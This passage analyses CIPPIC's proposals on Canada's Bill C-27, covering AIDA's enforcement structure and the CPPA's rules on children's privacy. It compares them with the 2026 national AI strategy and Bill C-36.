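Other critics shared the concern. A *Joint letter of concern* to the minister called it inappropriate for AI regulation to "fall completely under the auspices of ISED". The Centre for Digital Rights, an advocacy group, told MPs in testimony published on openparliament.ca that the commissioner should be an independent officer of Parliament with adequate funding. It wanted Canada to make a more serious commitment to the commissioner than it had made to its existing privacy regulators.

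CIPPIC's report did not connect its two requests, but extending AIDA from companies to government would have made the case for an independent enforcer much stronger. Without one, an official who answered to one minister would have had to investigate other ministers' departments, including the police.

### What the amendments changed

ISED acknowledged in November 2023 that stakeholders saw a conflict between enforcement and its economic priorities. It responded that the commissioner would run a centre of expertise, structurally separate from the department's other work, to track new risks and help other regulators. A reasonable argument for keeping this office near the people who write the rules is that so much of AIDA depended on future regulations, and enforcement would show what they needed to contain. But the two groups could share what they learned without both answering to the same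 minister.

The amendments gave the commissioner powers that previously belonged to the minister. The commissioner could demand a company's written accountability framework and its reasons for classifying a system as high-impact or not. With reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, the commissioner could conduct an audit directly, enter business premises, copy data and test the system. Under the original bill, the company or an auditor it hired would have conducted the audit.

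One new clause did protect the commissioner's independence. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner would have to refuse if there were no reasonable grounds for one, and explain why in writing. The commissioner would also have to publish a yearly report on enforcement.

The amendments would have given the commissioner more freedom to investigate, but the office would have stayed inside ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a system or withdraw it. If the minister had not named a commissioner, the minister would have exercised the commissioner's powers too. The amendments did not give the commissioner a fixed term or protection from dismissal, whereas members of the privacy tribunal in Part 2 of the same bill would have had terms of up to five years, and cabinet could have removed them only for cause.

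### CIPPIC's 2026 brief

CIPPIC returned to these questions in a brief for the industry committee's study of AI in strategic industries, and published a summary, *Toward a Framework for Rights-Based AI Regulation in Canada*, on 3 June 2026. The clinic called AIDA "an important first attempt" but did not want Parliament to reintroduce it. It again asked for a federal law based on the EU's risk levels, now with lighter obligations for open-source developers.

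CIPPIC also pointed out that departments assess their own compliance with the Directive, that its impact levels predate generative AI, and that people cannot enforce its rules in court. CIPPIC added that there was "no audit or enforcement", which is slightly too strong, since the Directive requires expert review of all but the lowest-risk systems and allows the Treasury Board to impose consequences. But the reviewer can come from another federal institution, and no outside body can compel a department to comply. CIPPIC wanted Parliament to turn the Directive's principles into legal rights, including rights to an explanation and human review, and to have an independent authority audit compliance.

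CIPPIC's 2026 proposal added a right to sue, which would let people harmed by AI seek a remedy even if a regulator did nothing. AIDA would have given them no claim of their own, and in 2023 CIPPIC had concentrated on who would enforce the act. CIPPIC also called for a "run-time" control on AI in places such as power grids and hospitals, which would monitor a system continuously and shut it down if it acted without authorization.

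Its seventh recommendation appears to contradict the 2023 report, in which CIPPIC called for "an independent regulator" to administer and enforce all of AIDA. CIPPIC told MPs that Canada should not govern AI through a single authority, just as it has no single regulator for the internet. It wanted departments and regulators to develop expertise in their own fields. The Privacy Commissioner, for example, would handle AI's effects on privacy.

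This changes CIPPIC's position on how many regulators there should be, but CIPPIC still asked for independent oversight. Several regulators can be independent, but those that AIDA's commissioner was meant to work with included the ministers of health and transport, who are not. If such ministers oversee AI in their own sectors, the conflict that CIPPIC saw at ISED could reappear there, unless CIPPIC's proposed audit authority had power over them too. CIPPIC's summary leaves unclear how far that authority would reach. Some uses of AI, such as hiring software, also have no obvious sector regulator.

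Like CIPPIC, part of the technology industry opposes a single regulator, but for different reasons. In comments on the government's planned AI strategy, CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, opposed a new "super-regulator" and preferred existing agencies with a small coordinating body, to avoid duplicated rules. CIPPIC wanted those agencies to enforce new legal rights.

### The government's 2026 strategy

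The government released its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, the day after CIPPIC posted its summary. The strategy makes safety "paramount", partly by modernizing privacy and online safety laws, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In it, the government promises new legislation over the next five years, as Law360 Canada's *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming* reported, but does not propose a general AI act. The law firm Miller Thomson concluded that the government was not considering such an act for now and was unlikely to revive AIDA. In *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm McCarthy Tétrault expected narrower rules aimed at particular risks.

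Evan Solomon, the AI minister, defended the strategy before the industry committee on 15 June. He placed the government between people who think any regulation might hurt the economy and people who want to stop AI altogether (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2026). The same day, the government introduced Bill C-36, a privacy bill that would create a new data protection regulator. Separate laws for separate risks would probably divide AI oversight among several bodies. CIPPIC now favours dividing oversight, but it wants those bodies to enforce a general AI law.

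## What did CIPPIC want changed in the privacy half of the bill?

CIPPIC's report on the CPPA was about children. Hua and Krishnamurthy acknowledged that the bill added protections for them, but thought it did "the bare minimum" compared with newer rules in the United Kingdom and California. They made three requests, on children's best interests, default settings and impact assessments. Bill C-36, the government's 2026 replacement for the CPPA, only partly meets these requests.

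### What the CPPA offered children

The bill classed all personal information about minors as sensitive. It required companies to take more care over how long they kept sensitive data, how they secured them and how they dealt with breaches. Michael Beauvais and Leslie Regan Shade, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How will Bill C-27 impact youth privacy?*, called this classification the most sweeping change in the bill, although the Privacy Commissioner's office had already treated children's data as sensitive. Colin Bennett, an academic who testified alongside Krishnamurthy, pointed out that the bill did not otherwise define "sensitive".

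Minors would also have had a stronger right to deletion. A company could refuse some requests because its retention policy already covered the data, but it could not use that reason against a minor. The bill weakened the right for everyone by letting a company anonymize data instead of deleting them. Brenda McPhail told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that people who asked for deletion would not expect this.

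A parent or guardian could exercise these rights for a minor, unless the minor wanted to exercise them and was capable of doing so. The bill did not set out how to judge capability. If a 14-year-old wanted to keep an account and her father wanted it deleted, the company would have had to decide whether she was capable of making that choice.

The bill also did not define "minor". The age of majority is 18 in Ontario and 19 in Nova Scotia, so an 18-year-old might have had the extra protection in Nova Scotia but not in Ontario. Hua and Krishnamurthy wanted a single definition in the act.

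### Best interests and default settings

The UK's Age-Appropriate Design Code took effect in 2020. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's privacy regulator, wrote its 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. California passed a similar law in September 2022, due to take effect in July 2024.

Both require companies to consider the best interests of the child when they design such services. Under the California act, a company whose commercial interests conflict with a child's should put the child's privacy, safety and well-being first. CIPPIC wanted the CPPA to make the child's best interests "the primary consideration" in every design decision that affected children's rights. Under that rule, a game studio could not have justified tracking young players' locations by pointing to advertising revenue.

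Hua and Krishnamurthy argued that this would be consistent with Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Canada ratified in 1991. It would be, but the Convention does not require it. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration", which is weaker than "the primary consideration". The article applies to courts, legislatures, administrative authorities and social welfare institutions. That list, which Hua and Krishnamurthy left out of their quotation, does not mention technology companies.

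In his testimony, Krishnamurthy was flexible about where the phrase should go and took no position on the Privacy Commissioner's suggestion to put it in the preamble. He thought it would influence how people read the rest of the act, including how a company weighed its own interests against a child's. That would help, but a preamble does not bind companies, and the report had asked for a legal duty.

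CIPPIC again followed the UK and California rules on default settings. It wanted any service that children were likely to use to start with high privacy settings, with location tracking off and no optional uses of data, such as personalization. Those rules allow a lower default only if the company can show that it is in children's best interests. Krishnamurthy told MPs that people can easily lose the benefit of a right if the default setting gives it away.

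CIPPIC wanted the highest privacy setting to be the default before anyone complained. This went further than the Canadian precedent, a case about Nexopia, once the country's largest social networking site for young people. Nexopia set every profile to "visible to all", and outside search engines could find them. The case shows that defaults can expose children. In 2012 the Privacy Commissioner recommended that Nexopia change the default, but asked only that the settings be reasonable and that users understand them.

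CIPPIC's proposal had a drawback that Hua and Krishnamurthy did not discuss. Adults also use many of the services that children are likely to use. These services would have to either give everyone the children's settings or find out who is a child, which could mean collecting more personal data.

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged California's act in court, and a federal judge blocked it in September 2023, five weeks before Krishnamurthy cited it to MPs. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on the act's impact assessments. It found that they probably violated the constitutional protection of free speech, because companies would have had to judge whether content on their services might harm children. The court sent the rest of the case back to the judge, who blocked the whole act again in March 2025.

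These rulings settle little for Canada, because the Charter allows reasonable limits on expression and CIPPIC wanted companies to assess how they used data, not their content. But the rulings left the UK code as the only possible source of practical experience while Parliament was studying Bill C-27.

### Did the assessment duty cover children?

Under the UK code, a company must complete a data protection impact assessment before it launches or makes major changes to a service that children are likely to use. The company has to describe what data it will collect and why, and assess how likely and how severe any harm would be. Larger companies are also expected to consult the public.

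The CPPA contained one similar duty, in section 18(4). Before using the legitimate interest exception, an organization had to identify the likely adverse effects on the person, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and meet any requirements set by regulation.

Hua and Krishnamurthy claimed that the assessment duty did "not apply to minors at all". The duty applied only when a company acted without consent, and they reasoned that minors' data were sensitive and therefore needed express consent.

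The bill's text does not support this. Section 15 required valid consent unless the act provided otherwise. Section 15(5) required that consent to be express unless implied consent was appropriate, given the person's expectations and the sensitivity of the data. A company could therefore rarely have relied on a minor's implied consent. But section 18 removed the need for any consent and did not exclude minors or sensitive data.

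The legitimate interest exception in section 18(3) would have applied only if the company's interest outweighed the harm, a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and the company was not trying to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. A company that met these conditions could have used a child's data without asking the child or a parent, but it would have had to do the assessment.

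Hua and Krishnamurthy appear to have confused implied consent with the exceptions to consent, since they described the assessment duty as covering "implied consent" situations. The bill treated the two separately, and under it relying on implied consent was inappropriate for an activity covered by the legitimate interest exception. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's summary, *Consumer Privacy Protection Act*, stated that children's information would need express consent "by default", which leaves room for exceptions.

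Krishnamurthy's testimony four months later fits the text better. He told MPs that the exceptions "could be very problematic" when applied to minors, which implies that companies could apply them. He also correctly said that the assessment duty applied only to the legitimate interest exception, and called this limit a problem for everyone, especially children.

Companies would have found the exception harder to use for children than for adults. With or without consent, section 12 allowed only purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the sensitivity of the data was a factor in that judgment.

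Even on the correct reading, the bill had a large gap, because it could require a company to assess a minor use of data but not the main one. For example, a company whose homework app recorded children's voices would not have needed an assessment if it obtained parents' consent to collect the recordings. It would have needed one if it then relied on its legitimate interest to use some of the recordings without consent to fix a fault in the app.

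CIPPIC proposed moving the duty out of section 18 so that it applied more widely. That would have closed the gap despite the mistake in the argument. Krishnamurthy suggested requiring an assessment whenever the use of data posed a high risk to privacy, which for children's data would mean "basically" all the time. Bennett also wanted companies to complete assessments before developing products involving minors. He found the absence of assessments strange because Canada had pioneered them and other countries had adopted them.

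### Could Parliament define "minor"?

The provinces set the age of majority under their constitutional power over property and civil rights. Teresa Scassa, another academic on the October 2023 panel, had suggested that the federal government kept the CPPA's rules on children modest because it worried about exceeding its powers. Hua and Krishnamurthy thought this worry was overstated.

CIPPIC based its argument for protecting children's privacy on Parliament's power to regulate trade and commerce, the basis for both PIPEDA and the CPPA. Federal product safety law already has special rules for toys, children's jewellery and children's sleepwear. CIPPIC saw the CPPA as a kind of product safety law too, and argued that if Parliament can protect children from a dangerous toy, it can protect them from an app that endangers their privacy.

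They also pointed out that federal law already sets age limits. The Tobacco and Vaping Products Act defines a "young person" as someone under 18, and the Cannabis Act has similar restrictions. Provinces can set a higher age for sales, and many have chosen 19. In the same way, a federal privacy law could set a national minimum, and provinces with comparable laws could offer more protection. Krishnamurthy assured MPs that stronger federal rules would not undermine Quebec's law.

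The comparisons to tobacco and cannabis law don't show what the trade and commerce power allows. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld Parliament's authority over tobacco advertising in 1995 under its criminal law power, and the Cannabis Act rests on the same power. Hua and Krishnamurthy also wrote that the federal government had set a minimum age of 18 for buying alcohol, but the provinces and territories set that age.

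Their conclusion holds without these examples. A definition of "minor" in the CPPA would only have determined who received extra protection under the act, without changing anyone's age of majority. If Parliament had the power to pass the act, it could almost certainly have included the definition. The government now seems to agree, because Bill C-36 contains one.

### Personal data as training material for AI

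Krishnamurthy said that the CPPA governed the data going into AI systems, while AIDA governed the systems' use. An AI company needs data to build its model, so the privacy law's exceptions help determine what it can build. He told the committee that small companies with little legal staff could now rent powerful tools with a credit card. One company, for example, had combined Amazon's cloud services to monitor prisoners' phone calls automatically. Clearview AI's use of public photographs was his main example of why the law needed to control both the data and their use.

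Krishnamurthy said that, as far as he knew, the legitimate interest exception was the main way companies in the European Union obtained training data. He did not want to abolish it, but thought European law had much stronger safeguards around it than the bill did. McPhail wanted the exception removed. She compared the CPPA to a tap that controlled the flow of data to AI, and said the exception opened the tap and took away the handle.

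Krishnamurthy's most specific concern was section 35, which let an organization disclose personal information without consent for statistics, study or research. Conservative MP Rick Perkins had noticed that the bill dropped PIPEDA's reference to scholarly work, so a business could use the exception too. The organization had to inform the Privacy Commissioner before disclosing the data, and committee chair Joël Lightbound asked whether that was enough oversight.

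Krishnamurthy thought notifying the Commissioner was not enough when an organization disclosed personal data for research without consent. The "research" might be training an AI model, which can retain some of its training data and reproduce it under persistent questioning. He also reminded MPs that the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data, began with a disclosure for research. Notifying the Commissioner would not require anyone to consider these risks, so he again asked for an impact assessment. He did not want to require individual consent every time, because that would obstruct useful research.

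His warning was sound, but section 35 did restrict disclosure for AI training. An organization also had to show that obtaining consent was impracticable and that it could not achieve its purpose without disclosing the information. Michael Geist feared that companies would interpret "impracticable" aggressively and that the Commissioner, whose findings sometimes took 12 to 18 months, would lack the resources to check.

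### The October 2023 amendments

Champagne sent the committee his proposed privacy amendments on 3 October 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue Sheets on the Study of Bill C-27* summarized them for the Commissioner's appearance that month. The minister wanted to recognize privacy as a fundamental right in the preamble and in the CPPA's purpose clause. He also proposed to mention "the special interests" of children in the preamble and add them to the section 12 factors for deciding whether a company's purpose was appropriate.

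This was close to CIPPIC's request. The Commissioner preferred "best interests of the child" because it was an established legal concept from the UN Convention. Courts and companies had no comparable history to draw on for "special interests". Still, the section 12 amendment would have put children's interests into a test that companies had to meet, which a change to the preamble alone would not have done.

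Geist and McPhail welcomed the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right but wanted it in section 12 too, where it would affect decisions about particular uses of data. Perkins objected that the purpose clause still gave businesses' need for data roughly the same weight as that right.

The summary of the letter mentions neither high default settings nor wider impact assessments. The committee never adopted any of the minister's amendments.

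### Bill C-36

Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It contains no AI act, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) showed no second-reading debate as of late July. When MPs returned in September, the bill's fate still depended on the autumn session, according to Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026).

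*Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a child as anyone under 18, which gives CIPPIC the national definition it wanted. The bill still does not explain how to tell whether a child is capable of exercising privacy rights, and "disposing" of data can still mean anonymizing them.

C-36 also defines "sensitive" information and lists children's data as an example. Its wording on this point may be slightly weaker than C-27's, although DLA Piper (2026) thinks C-36 goes a step further on children. C-27's CPPA simply classed minors' data as sensitive, whereas C-36 makes sensitivity depend on the circumstances and includes a child's information "as the case may be", so a company might argue that some children's data do not qualify.

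According to *Federal bill aimed at strengthening privacy rights of Canadians*, C-36 would require the regulator to consider the "best interests of children" alongside economic growth, the purpose of the act and the general public interest. CIPPIC wanted companies to treat those interests as the primary consideration. Champagne had proposed listing children's interests as a separate factor, but section 12 of C-36 does not do so. The bill has no preamble, but it recognizes a fundamental right of privacy alongside organizations' need to use data.

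The bill has no section devoted to default settings. It goes further than C-27 on impact assessments. Torys (2026) reports that an organization would have to complete an assessment before relying on legitimate interest and before sending personal information outside Canada. Many apps store data abroad, so the second requirement could affect many children's services. But that assessment would cover the risks of the transfer, not the design of the product. If the homework app's maker had parents' consent and kept the recordings in Canada, neither requirement would apply.

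C-36 partly addresses Krishnamurthy's concern about research. Its list of exceptions has no separate section for disclosing data for statistics or research, but its legitimate interest exception covers disclosure, whereas C-27's covered only collection and use. A company could therefore try to share data for AI training under that exception, but it would first have to do the assessment he asked for.

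The biggest change is that C-36 would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. A member of that body, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints, and the company or the complainant could ask the Commission to review the decision (Fasken, 2026). The Commission could issue binding orders and impose penalties. Gowling WLG gives the maximums as $10 million or 3% of global revenue, with a higher tier of $25 million or 5%.

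Philippe Dufresne, the current Privacy Commissioner of Canada, welcomed the stronger powers, the assessments and the reference to children's best interests. In a statement from his office, he noted the loss of his private-sector role without criticizing it. CFJC Today reported that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called the new regulator independent. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* disputes this, because cabinet would appoint the Commission and it would report to Solomon, who is also trying to attract AI investment.

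OpenMedia's objection closely resembles the one CIPPIC made to AIDA in 2023. CIPPIC could then contrast AIDA's enforcer with a privacy commissioner who answered to Parliament, but C-36 would remove that contrast for the private sector. Twelve days before the bill was introduced, CIPPIC published a summary in which it expected the Privacy Commissioner to handle AI's effects on privacy. Under C-36, however, the Commissioner would oversee only the government's handling of personal information.
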